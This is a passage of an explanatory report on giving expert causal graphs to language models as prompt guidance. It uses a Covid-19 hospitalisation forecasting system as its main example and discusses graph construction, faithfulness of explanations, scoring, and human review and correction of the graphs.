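# Expert causal graphs that guide language models: human inspection, correction and interpretability

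## What an expert causal graph is and what it could explain

A causal graph is a diagram of named factors with arrows that run from cause to effect. Epidemiologists and other specialists draw these graphs to record how they believe some part of the world works. Researchers have begun giving them, often written out as sentences, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They want predictions that are better and that people can check. A specialist who can read the graph might see why the model answered as it did and correct any errors.

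Zhao, Wang and Yang (2025) built one such system, EGO-Prompt, in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* One of its tasks was to forecast Covid-19 hospitalisations in American states. The model receives a description of one state in one week and chooses one of five labels for the following week, from "substantial decreasing" through "stable" to "substantial increasing". A change between 1 and 3 is moderate, and anything larger is substantial. In the description of Vermont, 81% of people have had at least one vaccine dose. Hospitalisations have averaged 9.8 per 100,000 people over five weeks, with a rise of 1.2 in the latest week. Reported cases have climbed much faster, from 216.0 to 398.7 per 100,000 in two weeks. The correct label, which the model does not see, is "moderate increasing".

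All of this reaches the model as a prompt, the text that a model receives and responds to. Along with the description, the system supplies eight causal statements by an expert, which the model first uses to write short guidance for the state. One statement links vaccination coverage to population immunity, because higher coverage raises the share of immune people. Another links immunity to reported cases and hospitalisations. A third links reported cases to hospitalisations and government restrictions, because a rise in cases usually comes before a rise in admissions and can lead governments to tighten their rules. Together the eight statements connect nine factors with thirteen arrows, and every route along the arrows ends at next week's change in hospitalisations. This is an expert graph, a causal graph that people who know the field have written and given to a model as guidance.

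### Reading the arrows

Three of the nine factors are enough to show how such a graph works:

vaccination coverage → population immunity → reported cases

Each factor is a node. The glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines an arrow from A to B to mean that if A had been different, the expected value or the probability of B would have been different too. If Vermont had vaccinated fewer people, immunity would probably have been lower and cases higher. Changing the number of reported cases would not change vaccination, since if the state had tested fewer people, reported cases would have dropped but vaccination coverage would have stayed the same. Missing arrows also have meaning. By drawing no arrow directly from vaccination to cases, the expert claims that vaccination lowers cases only through immunity.

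An arrow in a causal graph shows the existence and direction of an effect, but not its sign, size or shape (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020, *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*). The sentences in the Covid graph supply some of this missing information. For example, "stronger immunity reduces" new infections gives the sign of the effect, but none of the eight sentences gives a size.

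Most causal graphs, including this one, are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Epidemics involve feedback, because cases lead to restrictions, which then reduce cases. The usual way to represent this in a DAG is to give each node a date. Igelström and colleagues define a node as a variable at one point in time, so a feedback loop becomes a chain from this week's value to next week's. In the Covid graph, past hospitalisation levels affect restriction policy, which affects the next week's change in hospitalisations.

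Zhao and colleagues add that they do not use their graph for strict causal inference, so they do not hold it to the statistical assumptions that such inference requires. One of these assumptions is called "faithfulness", and it concerns how well a graph matches the patterns of independence in a set of data. It is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations, which is important later in this report.

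### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, depends heavily on how common each label is (*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, 2024). If four weeks in five are stable, a program that always answers "stable" has an accuracy of 0.8 but is no use to a hospital.

The F1 score measures performance on one label at a time. Suppose 20 of 100 cases are truly "moderate increasing", and the model gives that label 25 times and is right 15 times. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall, the share of the true cases that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. Five labels produce five F1 scores. Zhao and colleagues report their weighted average, in which each label counts in proportion to its number of true cases. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification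 Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same definition of weighted F1.

They also set aside two groups of 100 cases from each dataset, a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the prompt and the graph. The version that does best there probably owes some of its score to luck, so they measure how good it is on the test set, which should play no part in the choice.

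Both scores compare labels with outcomes. Two systems that give the same hundred labels get the same F1, however differently they arrived at them.

### One drawing with three meanings

The arrow from vaccination coverage to population immunity can mean at least three things, and it looks the same for each.

If we read the graph as a description of the world, it is a claim about people in Vermont and their immune systems. A study of vaccinated and unvaccinated people could show that the claim is wrong without involving a language model.

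The same arrow in a prompt is an instruction, and how well it works is a separate question from whether it is true. A true arrow may not help a model that would have taken it into account anyway, and a false one might even raise the model's score if it happened to steer the model away from a mistake it tends to make.

Finally, the arrow could belong to a graph of how the model reaches its answer. Its nodes would then be what the model represents about conditions in Vermont from the text, rather than the conditions themselves. The arrow would mean that what the model represents about vaccination affects what it represents about immunity, which in turn affects the label. To test this, someone would have to change the vaccination figures in the description, leave the rest alone, and see what changes as a result. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention.

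Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They note that when an expert supplies a graph for studying a model, it usually runs from concepts to text to prediction. Real conditions give rise to a description, which gives rise to an answer. A graph of the model's own inference runs from text to concepts to prediction, and researchers have to infer both the concepts and the arrows from the model, as their method tries to do. Other researchers draw causal graphs of a model's internal parts, such as its neurons. These are also graphs of the model, but they use terms that few epidemiologists could work with.

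An expert graph describes the world, and somebody uses it as instructions for a model. The claim that it makes the model interpretable treats it as a graph of the model itself. Zhao and colleagues write that their system outputs a refined graph that "improves interpretability", and this change of meaning is easy to miss because the notation stays the same. *Critique of impure reason*, on the reasoning of medical language models, lists causal relationships, clinical reasoning pathways and decision-making logic together as things that a DAG can represent transparently. A DAG can represent each of these, but a DAG of how a disease develops does not show how a program makes decisions just because the program was given a copy. If a model followed its instructions exactly, one graph would represent the disease, the clinical reasoning and the model's decisions, but whether a model does so has to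 be checked for that model.

### Readable, correctable, plausible, faithful

"Interpretable" covers several properties, and an expert graph has some of them more securely than others.

A graph is readable if someone who knows the field can tell what each part of it means. The Covid graph easily meets this standard, and an epidemiologist could find two faults in it just by reading. The eighth statement has arrows from past hospitalisations and restriction policy to next week's change, but the explanation beneath it covers only past hospitalisations. The first statement connects demographics to vaccination through age and vulnerability, but the demographic entry for Vermont gives no ages. It lists the size of the population, the size of the Black population and how the state voted.

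Correctability means that this epidemiologist can then change the faulty statement and run the system with the new version. This doesn't require retraining the model, which would mean adjusting its numerical weights, because the graph is text in a prompt.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or structure produces the model's answer, rather than merely agreeing with it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes these terms from earlier work, argues for keeping them apart, and criticizes researchers for conflating them. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. If that assumption is wrong, a convincing explanation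 does more harm than an unconvincing one.

Vermont shows how the two can differ. An expert could use the graph to justify the right label by arguing that reported cases have nearly doubled in two weeks and that admissions follow cases, so admissions will go up. A model could reach the same label more simply. Hospitalisations rose by 1.2 in the latest week, and the prompt defines a moderate change as one between 1 and 3, so a model that just carried last week's change forward would be right. This method uses at most one of the graph's thirteen arrows, and a model without any graph could apply it. The expert's justification would still be plausible and, as epidemiology, possibly true, even if the model had not reasoned that way.

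Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe two extremes of explanation. A printout of all a model's weights would be perfectly faithful to the model but would convince nobody. If a researcher instead asked people which features they would rely on and presented their replies as an account of the model, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but unconnected to the model. An expert graph is close to this second extreme, because people wrote it from their own understanding of the field. However, the graph enters the system before the answer is produced, so it has a chance to shape the answer. Lyu and colleagues also warn that a model does not necessarily use the information it contains, and the same warning applies to information it is given, such as an expert graph.

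Other combinations of these properties are possible too. A graph recovered from a model's behaviour may be readable and fairly faithful, but redrawing one of its arrows doesn't change the model. A program that computes its answers from a table of ten thousand coefficients is easy to alter, and the table is faithful because it determines the answers, but hardly anyone could read it.

An explanation can also be useful without showing how a program reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because the silly-looking highlights would make them suspicious, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program decided.

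Jacovi and Goldberg draw some rules from this that apply to expert graphs. Human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, so an epidemiologist's approval of the Covid graph is evidence about epidemics and about how convincing the graph is, not about how the model reasons. A test of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. A higher F1 after someone adds a graph would therefore suggest that the extra text improved some answers, but it would not show whether the model reasoned from vaccination to immunity to cases or merely gave more weight to the last line of the description. They also think designers who call a system interpretable by construction need to prove it.

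They accept, however, that an explanation will fail somewhere because it simplifies, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. The Covid graph might be a fairly good description of how a model reaches its answer in weeks when cases surge, and a bad one in quiet weeks. That could be good enough for a hospital planner, if someone had found out in which weeks the graph was accurate.

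### The claim at its strongest

Tennant and colleagues argue that drawing and sharing a DAG makes a researcher's assumptions explicit and opens them to scrutiny. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) reports that health researchers increasingly recommend graphs built from literature and expert knowledge for this purpose. A language model that forecasts hospitalisations without a graph also relies on assumptions about vaccines and admissions, but they are somewhere in its weights, where epidemiologists can't see them to object. Putting an expert graph in the prompt lets people inspect at least some of the forecast's premises without looking inside the model. This seems to me the safest part of the case for expert graphs, because it requires only that people can read them.

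Scrutiny depends on people publishing their graphs and others looking at them. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health studies that reported using DAGs. Ninety made none available, and only eight of the rest cited a source for any of their arrows.

Experts can also be wrong or disagree. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists personal bias and differing opinions among the drawbacks of relying on them. A written graph makes these problems manageable, because two epidemiologists who disagree can point to the arrow they disagree about.

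Li and colleagues argue that tracing the causal relations behind a model's output makes it easier to find the source of a false or harmful answer and fix it promptly. With an expert graph, the fix can be made by editing a sentence. A public health department that couldn't retrain a commercial model could still delete the unsupported arrow from restriction policy, or write a proper explanation for it, in an afternoon. The edit will change the model's forecasts only if they depend on that sentence.

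The most ambitious possibility is that experts could also learn from the graph. In earlier methods, Zhao and colleagues observe, experts supply knowledge to the model but get no corrections back. Their system lets a program revise the graph after wrong predictions and gives the revised version to the experts. If the program adds an arrow that the experts left out and the forecasts improve, the experts have reason to investigate a causal link that the field may have overlooked.

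How far such a lead can be trusted depends on why the score improved. The program keeps an edit because it raised the score, which can happen because the new arrow is true of epidemics or because the new wording suits the model. Zhao and colleagues remark that the best way to integrate an expert's graph varies from one language model to another, a difference that nothing about epidemics would lead us to expect.

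## Writing the graph and connecting it to the model

The expert starts from the case descriptions, because the graph has to fit the descriptions it accompanies. In EGO-Prompt, each node stands for one labelled block of the description. Vermont's description has eight blocks, and a ninth node stands for the change in hospitalisations that the model has to forecast.

If a node has no matching block, the model gets no information about it. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to add a new variant of the virus, which could raise cases regardless of vaccination coverage. Tennant and colleagues advise researchers to draw such factors even if nobody has measured them, and 53 of the 144 graphs they could examine included at least one. But the description of Vermont that the model reads would not include whether the variant had arrived there. The expert must either add a field to every description or leave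 the variant out and accept a less complete account of the epidemic.

Blocks can also be too coarse. The healthcare block for Vermont combines access, affordability, prevention, treatment, population health and income disparity. Tennant and colleagues call a node that contains several variables a "super-node", and found them in 25 graphs. An arrow from a super-node doesn't show which of its variables has the effect. Here the explanation beneath the arrow helps, because it names access to care as the reason some states distribute vaccines more effectively. *DoWhy* (2021) reports that experts often struggle to choose factors at the right level of detail.

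The expert then writes each arrow as a sentence, with its mechanism underneath. In one of the Covid statements, an arrow runs from intensive care and staffing conditions to restriction policy, and the mechanism given is that governments tend to tighten their rules when beds are full or staff are short. Writing down the mechanism also helps catch mistakes, because an expert who can't state one has a reason to doubt the arrow. According to *DoWhy*, domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and the Covid graph may contain an example. The reason given for the arrow from past hospitalisations to next week's change is that the two have a "strong relation". That is a reasonable forecasting rule, but it isn't a mechanism. A mechanism might be that the people now in hospital infected others, who will need beds a week or two later.

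The expert also needs to think about which arrows to leave out. Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow between any two factors unless there is a reason to omit it, because leaving it out means claiming that the direct effect is exactly zero. The Covid graph has nine nodes, which allow at most 36 arrows without a cycle. It uses 13 of them, or 36%, while the median in Tennant and colleagues' review was 46%. The format does not distinguish an arrow the expert rejected from one the expert never considered. For instance, the Covid graph has no arrow from hospitalisations to intensive care conditions, although Covid patients fill intensive care beds. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* that experts usually find it easier to list the relations they know than to eliminate all the implausible ones. A short list of rejected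 arrows, kept beside the graph, would show which omissions were deliberate.

To check for cycles, the expert tries to put the nodes in an order in which every arrow points forward. The Covid graph has such an order: demographics, healthcare, intensive care, vaccination, immunity, cases, hospitalisations, restrictions, next week's change. If no such order exists, the graph contains a cycle. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to common pitfalls, recommends dating the nodes, which can remove the cycle. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used a quicker method in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* The language models that drafted their graph proposed that sleep and stress affect each other, as do stress and heart rate. For each pair, the researchers kept only the direction that seemed likelier. This produces a valid DAG but discards an effect that may well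 be real.

Researchers at the workshops described in *Lost without a cause* often raised two-way relations as an obstacle to using DAGs at all. *Mapping the Complexity of Suicide by Combining Participatory Modeling and Network Science* warns that cognitive limitations can stop experts from noticing feedback loops, so some loops are never drawn. A graph that passes the check may therefore still describe a system full of feedback.

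Finally, the expert should mark uncertain relations. EGO-Prompt's format has no field for this. Its statements contain words such as "usually" and "often", but these describe how regularly an effect occurs, not how sure the expert is that it exists. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023) offer a simple method in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*. They had clinicians rate each possible link from 0 (no relationship) to 3 (a strong one), and kept links with a high median and a low spread. The spread matters because experts can disagree about a link even when its median is high. If five experts rate one link 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, both have a median of 3, but two of the five think the second link doesn't exist.

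Dropping the second link, or keeping it without comment, would hide the dispute again. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* suggests representing this kind of doubt as a set of alternative graphs, drawn before anyone looks at the results. The expert could then run the same case through the language model with each graph. If the forecast for Vermont is the same with and without the disputed arrow, the dispute can be settled later.

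### How far experts agree

Published graphs vary widely in size. The largest graph in each article that Tennant and colleagues examined had from 3 to 28 nodes (median 12) and from 3 to 99 arrows (median 29). These differences don't measure disagreement, because the articles addressed different questions, and the reviewers chose not to judge whether any graph was plausible. More importantly, none of the 234 articles reported checking its graph against its data.

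Deng and Du found little more rigour in four leading medical journals. Of 72 graphs, 50 had no stated basis for their arrows, and only 11 had any reported expert involvement. In 39 cases, the statistical analysis did not follow the graph. Nineteen analyses did not adjust for every common cause shown in the graph, mostly because data were missing, and 23, including some of the same ones, adjusted for factors that the graph did not call for. So a published graph may not match the analysis its authors carried out, let alone what their field believes.

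Lin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the causal relations among the eight factors in "Asia", a standard teaching example about lung disease. The participants read descriptions of the factors but did not see the accepted graph. They broadly agreed about some pairs of factors and disagreed widely about others. Some consistently gave scores near the extremes, while others were much more cautious. Lin and colleagues stress that confidence is different from accuracy, and that an overconfident participant can add false arrows that a hesitant one would have left out.

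*Collaborative Development of Feedback Concept Maps for Virtual Patient–Based Clinical Reasoning Education* compared concept maps that individuals and groups drew for the same two patients, one with hepatitis E and one with mononucleosis. The maps linked findings, tests, diagnoses and treatments, but the links were not necessarily causal. The individual maps varied widely. Group discussion produced larger maps, but these still differed between groups. One hepatitis workshop ended with 56 elements and the other with 33. The group maps also resembled their own members' maps more than they resembled each other. A graph labelled "expert consensus" may therefore depend a good deal on who took part in the discussion.

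In other cases experts agree readily. *Urinary tract infections in children* describes a diagnostic graph that specialists from six fields discussed over several workshops. Many of the relations were uncontroversial because they linked clear, often visible events in an obvious order. The specialists started from a core team's draft, which probably made agreement easier. The clinicians in Hill and colleagues' study also agreed strongly about serious spinal conditions, though only half of the original 16 completed the second stage and went on to the first workshop, where they discussed their ratings. Restriction policies and public behaviour have no such visible sequence, so I expect experts to disagree more about those parts of the Covid graph than about immunity and infection.

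Experts sometimes disagree about whether an effect is direct. In an example from *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), two experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields and that political conflict affects famine, but they disagree about whether conflict can cause famine directly or only through something else. The wording of the question can create or conceal this disagreement. Lin and colleagues distinguish between asking whether one factor directly affects another and asking whether it lies anywhere upstream. In the Covid graph, vaccination has no direct effect on reported cases but is upstream of them. An expert who hears the first question as the second will add an unnecessary arrow. Lin and colleagues also warn that asking imperfect experts direct questions about one pair at a time can produce cycles, because no one is looking at the whole graph.

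Data can expose some errors in a graph, though not conclusively. Shaposhnyk and colleagues tested a graph about sleep and health drawn by people with limited knowledge of the subject. Two of its arrows, from physical activity to stress and from stress to heart rate, had no statistically significant support. But the arrow from stress to heart rate was significant in a second graph, which an algorithm had produced from the same data, so the strength of the evidence for an arrow depends on what else is in the graph.

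Anyone who wants a more reliable graph can collect several drafts and reconcile them. *Reflection on modern methods* describes four phases: the experts brainstorm a first draft, narrow it to one outcome, comment on graphs the researchers drew from the literature, and combine the results into one or more final graphs. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* starts from published studies instead and records each choice in a decision log, which would let a later reader see why an arrow is there. However, the scoping review *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* found limited information on how to consult experts.

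### Turning the drawing into text

A language model usually receives the graph as text, and there are many ways to write the same arrows. Here are four of them for the route from vaccination to immunity to cases:

| Format | The same two arrows |
|---|---|
| Sentences | Vaccination coverage causes population immunity. Population immunity causes reported cases. |
| List of pairs | (vaccination coverage, population immunity), (population immunity, reported cases) |
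| Matrix, with causes as rows and effects as columns | 0 1 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 |
| JSON, a data format, listing the causes of each factor | population immunity: [vaccination coverage]; reported cases: [population immunity] |

In *CausalGraph2LLM*, Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (2024) compared seven formats, including these. They asked models to find a factor's direct causes or effects, the starting and end points of the graph, the factors that lie between two others, and the common causes of several factors. The models' scores depended on the format, even though every format contained the answers. Mistral, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.21 at finding intermediate factors when the graph was in JSON, and 0.46 when it was in either of two formats designed for graphs. Every model had its lowest average score with the matrix. Even the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, among the strongest models of the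 time, varied by about 60% with the format.

No format was best for everything. JSON made it easier to find a factor's causes, probably because this version listed them. GPT-4 did particularly well with one of the graph formats, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did particularly well with JSON. The order in which the text described the arrows also mattered.

These models are now old, so their scores don't reliably predict how often a current model would misread a graph with nine nodes and thirteen arrows. Zhao, Wang and Yang used newer models in 2025, but they wrote all their graphs as sentences, so their results don't show whether another format would have worked better. Someone building a system today can find out which format works best by writing the graph in each one and asking the chosen model a few dozen questions, such as which factors directly affect restriction policy.

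A second finding from Sheth and colleagues may hold true for longer. They gave models two well-known graphs, one about car insurance and one about monitoring patients, first with real names for the factors and then with random labels. The models did better with the real names, which means that a model can answer partly from what it learned about insurance or medicine in training. Expert graphs always have meaningful names, so when a model correctly reports that immunity reduces cases, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it drew on the graph or its training.

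People misread graphs too. When Tennant and colleagues extracted data from the 144 graphs, their first count of nodes or arrows was wrong for 56 of them. Errors were somewhat rarer when all the arrows ran left to right or top to bottom, although the difference could be due to chance. It makes sense to keep a tidy drawing for people and a text version for the model, and to have software generate one from the other so that the two match.

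### From the graph to the guidance

Zhao and colleagues call the expert graph in EGO-Prompt a semantic causal graph. Formally, it is a set of triples, each with a cause, an effect and a relation between them written in ordinary language. They exempt the graph from the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions used in statistics.

Under the causal Markov assumption, once we know a factor's direct causes, only the factors it affects can help us predict it any better. In the Covid graph, the only direct cause of reported cases is population immunity. If the assumption held, then among states with equal immunity, knowing vaccination coverage would not help us predict reported cases. Conversely, under the faithfulness assumption, if two factors are independent in the data, the reason must be the graph's structure and not two effects that happen to cancel out.

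Exempting the graph from the Markov assumption spares the expert from defending it against every correlation in the data. It also makes the graph harder to refute. If vaccination predicted cases among states with equal immunity, a statistician could normally object that the graph was missing an arrow or a common cause. Without the assumption, that pattern doesn't contradict the graph.

The system then uses the graph in two stages. First, a graph model receives the case description, the whole graph and instructions, and writes the reasoning guidance, a short text about the case. The predictor then receives the same description and the guidance, but not the graph, and chooses a label. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same language model does both jobs, with different prompts.

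They give two reasons for not handing the graph straight to the predictor. A graph that covers every case contains material that is irrelevant to this one, and a case may lack information that the graph mentions. In the graph for another of their tasks, predicting the severity of road crashes, a driver's blood alcohol raises the risk of death. In the crash they print as an example, nobody tested the second driver's blood, so that statement can't be applied to him. The graph model is supposed to filter out statements like this. It is instructed to write a numbered list of causal statements grounded in the graph and the details of the case, each with its mechanism where one is available.

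For Vermont, the guidance might look like this. The text is illustrative and is not output from EGO-Prompt:

1. Vaccination coverage is high and still rising, which increases population immunity.
2. Immunity is rising rapidly, which should reduce new infections and severe cases.
3. Reported cases rose from 216.0 to 398.7 per 100,000 in two weeks, and admissions usually follow cases.
4. Staffing shortages are worse than the national average, which makes tighter restrictions more likely.
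5. Hospitalisations rose by 1.2 in the latest week, and recent trends are closely related to next week's change.

This list omits three of the eight published statements. The first, about demographics, needs ages, which the description lacks. The second, about the effects of good healthcare on vaccination and immunity, is omitted because those effects should already be visible in the figures for both. The third, that high hospitalisation levels lead to restrictions, is omitted because the description doesn't say whether 9.8 per 100,000 counts as high. All three omissions are defensible, but another writer could reasonably have kept the second or the third.

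The list also doesn't determine the answer. Rising immunity should reduce admissions and rising cases should increase them, but the graph doesn't show which effect is stronger. To choose between "stable" and "moderate increasing", the predictor has to estimate whether the change will be above or below 1 per 100,000. The graph model might do part of this forecasting in the guidance by calling one effect "slight" and another "sharp". An expert reading the guidance would then see familiar causes from the graph mixed with the model's own estimates of their strength.

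### What the derivation assumes

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for replacing the graph with the guidance. Let x be the case description, G the graph, y a label and z any guidance that the graph model might write. The probability of a label is a sum over all possible guidance:

p(y | x, G) = Σ_z p(y | x, G, z) × p(z | x, G)

Their first assumption is that once we have the description and the guidance, the graph makes no further difference to the label, so that p(y | x, G, z) = p(y | x, z). The second is that the graph model always writes the same guidance, z*, for the same description and graph. Then p(z | x, G) is 1 for z* and 0 for everything else, the sum shrinks to one term, and

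p(y | x, G) = p(y | x, z*)

They conclude that the guidance can replace the graph "without losing any predictive information".

The first assumption is true of this system, but only because the predictor never receives G, so G can influence its answer only through the guidance. The assumption would still be true if the graph model wrote terrible guidance. Suppose the guidance left out the third item in the list above, about rising cases. The equation would still describe the system correctly, but a predictor with the full graph could have used the missing statement and perhaps given a better forecast. The derivation doesn't compare these two predictors.

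Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the graph is the same for every case. But removing the graph could still lead to more mistakes, just as people make more mistakes without a multiplication table, even though the table is the same for every problem.

We could instead take y to be what actually happened in Vermont. The first assumption still holds, this time because the graph is the same for every state, so neither it nor the guidance can contain a fact about Vermont that the description lacks. The guidance can help only by getting the predictor to make better use of facts it already has. That is a good purpose, but it concerns the predictor's limits, and we can't tell from an equation about information whether the guidance achieves it.

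Repeated runs would test the second assumption. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed instructions and a fixed output format make the graph model "almost" deterministic, but two lists in the same format can have different contents. They also report that language models give varying outputs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. They say their method's performance can vary by up to 20%, and they report the best of three runs for each experiment. Some of that variation comes from the program that revises the prompts and the graph, so we can't infer from it how much the guidance for a fixed graph would change. Still, the variation they report is hard to reconcile with treating z* as a single repeatable text.

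If the guidance varies between runs, the sum keeps more than one term. Suppose the graph model's guidance mentions immunity in seven runs out of ten, and the predictor outputs "moderate increasing" with probability 0.5 when it does and 0.8 when it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. Somebody who reads one guidance text sees only one of several that the system might have used. A hospital that wants to check a forecast later would need to save the guidance that accompanied it, because running the system again may produce different guidance.

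The larger difficulty is that the predictor could ignore the guidance even if both assumptions were true. It receives the description x as well as the guidance z*, and the equation allows p(y | x, z*) to equal p(y | x), in which case the predictor answers from the description alone. In the Vermont example, carrying forward last week's rise of 1.2 gives the right label without the guidance. Withholding the description would force the predictor to rely on the guidance, but it would also lose any detail that the guidance omitted.

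### One stage or two

Zhao and colleagues did test the two-stage design by removing it and using a single model. Both versions used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, and these were the weighted F1 scores:

| Task | Single model | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 hospitalisations | 0.397 | 0.399 |
| Crash severity | 0.247 | 0.333 |
| Choice of transport in Switzerland | 0.445 | 0.498 |

For Covid, the second stage made almost no difference. Accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.41, which is two more correct answers in a test set of 100. The gains on the other tasks are larger, but the method is unstable, with reported variation of up to 20%. If that variation is relative to the score, the gain for transport (about 12%) is within it, while the gain for crashes (about 35%) is well beyond it. However, accuracy in the crash task rose by only four percentage points, from 0.34 to 0.38.

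The crash result might be real, and filtering might explain it. Crash reports have many fields, and the alcohol example shows how a general statement can fail to fit a particular case. However, the second stage also gives the system an extra step and an extra passage about the case before it answers, which could help even if the passage contained no expert knowledge. A better control would keep both stages but have the first model write its notes from the description without the graph. If those notes raised the score just as much, the improvement would come from the extra step rather than the expert's knowledge.

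## Having people inspect and correct the graph

EGO-Prompt uses the same expert graph for every case and writes separate reasoning guidance for each one. People can read and change both texts. An epidemiologist who thinks the Vermont forecast is wrong has to find out which text contains the mistake, because correcting the graph can also change the forecasts for every other state.

### Four faults and where to fix them

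A reviewer who reads the graph can find a missing cause, a reversed arrow, a true link with a wrong explanation, or a relation that usually holds but fails in the case being examined.

The Covid graph doesn't show past hospitalisations as a cause of intensive care conditions. The reviewer could add a sentence: "Past hospitalisation levels affect intensive care and staffing conditions, because each additional patient needs a bed and nursing time." Both factors already have blocks in the case description, so the description can stay as it is. The reviewer should repeat the check for cycles, since any new arrow can create one.

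An arrow can point the wrong way. For example, a draft might have an arrow from restriction policy to intensive care conditions, with the explanation that governments tighten their rules when beds are full. The explanation describes the opposite direction, so the reviewer reverses the arrow and keeps the explanation. However, restrictions may also relieve hospitals some weeks later. If the expert meant that effect, the arrow was right, and the reviewer should correct the explanation instead.

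Wrong explanations are easy to miss because a reviewer who looks only at the diagram won't see them. Suppose the sentence explaining the arrow from vaccination to immunity said that a vaccine protects people within a day. The arrow would be right, but a model could conclude that this week's vaccinations will reduce next week's admissions. A reviewer who read the sentence would change "a day" to "about two weeks" and leave the arrow as it is.

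The remaining kind of fault affects only a single case. Suppose the guidance for Vermont points to a sharp rise in reported cases and adds that admissions usually follow, but the reviewer knows that a state laboratory cleared a backlog that week and reported hundreds of old tests. The graph is still right that cases tend to precede admissions, but much of this rise comes from the old tests. The reviewer can delete the item from Vermont's guidance or add a note about the backlog, then run the predictor again. EGO-Prompt passes the guidance straight to the predictor, so a health department would have to add a pause between the two steps for this review.

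Fixing a fault in the wrong place can affect many forecasts. A department that forecasts for 50 states every week makes 2,600 forecasts a year. If it deleted the arrow from cases to hospitalisations because of one backlog, all of them would lose a useful relation. If it corrected the vaccine sentence only in Vermont's guidance, the error would remain in the other 49 states and return to Vermont a week later. A reviewer can ask whether the same correction would be right for a different state in a different month, in which case it belongs in the graph.

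*Think-on-Graph* (2023) describes an error that could affect more than one answer, in a graph of facts rather than causes. A language model gave a wrong answer about a baseball team's stadium, and tracing its path through the graph revealed a link with an outdated name. Correcting that link would fix the answer and any later answer that used the link.

The two kinds of correction need different approval. The epidemiologist responsible for Vermont can approve a change to the state's guidance without a second reviewer, but should do so before the outcome is known, since hindsight makes almost any correction look sensible. The log should contain the original guidance, the change, the reason for it, the time, and the forecast before and after. A change to the shared graph should be approved by a second expert who did not propose it, after the team has run the old and new versions on a set of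 saved cases to see which forecasts change. The log for these changes should contain the old and new wording, the evidence, both experts' names, any objection and a version number. The saved forecasts also give a first hint of whether the model responds to corrections at all, but separate tests are needed to establish this.

### Choosing which arrows to review

Carefully reviewing all 36 pairs among nine factors takes time. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, use data to direct the expert to the pairs that look wrong. Their method relies on conditional independence. Two factors are conditionally independent if, once we know a third, neither helps us predict the other.

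If the Covid graph is complete, for example, vaccination coverage should make no difference to reported cases among states with equal immunity. Suppose we have 100 weekly records, all with high immunity. Cases rose in 10 of the 50 records with high vaccination coverage and in 25 of the 50 with low coverage. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the program marks a missing connection between vaccination and cases.

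The expert then decides between two explanations of the connection that both fit the data. Vaccination might reduce cases in some way that the measure of immunity doesn't capture. Or access to healthcare might raise vaccination and also change how many people get tested, in which case an arrow from vaccination to cases would be a mistake.

A similar test can find unnecessary arrows. The Covid graph has arrows to hospitalisations from both immunity and cases. If hospitalisations did not vary with immunity among records with equal cases, the direct arrow from immunity might be unnecessary, or there might be too few records to show its effect.

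Ankan and Textor also rank the missing arrows by how much each would improve the graph's fit to the data, so a reviewer with limited time can start with the most important. In their experiment, the method outperformed algorithms that use data alone when the expert chose the right direction for at least two in three new arrows, which seems achievable for a specialist. However, the data were simulated, and their proof of concept used a language model as the expert, although they also built an interface for human experts.

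The tests will raise some false alarms. The Covid graph leaves 23 pairs unconnected, and even if all those omissions were correct, a test with the usual 5% threshold would mark about one of them. Zhao and colleagues also don't require their EGO-Prompt graph to satisfy the causal Markov assumption, so a marked pair gives the expert a reason to check the graph but doesn't prove it wrong.

In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) choose questions by how much the expert's answer is likely to narrow down the possible graphs. For each pair of variables, the expert can choose an arrow in either direction or no arrow. The method allows for mistakes, so a single answer changes the probability of an arrow without settling it. In a simplified version with only two answers, if an arrow has even odds of being real and an expert who is right four times in five endorses it,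 its probability rises to 0.8. A second expert's answer could lower it again, so the method suits fields where specialists disagree.

### Getting a correction back to the model

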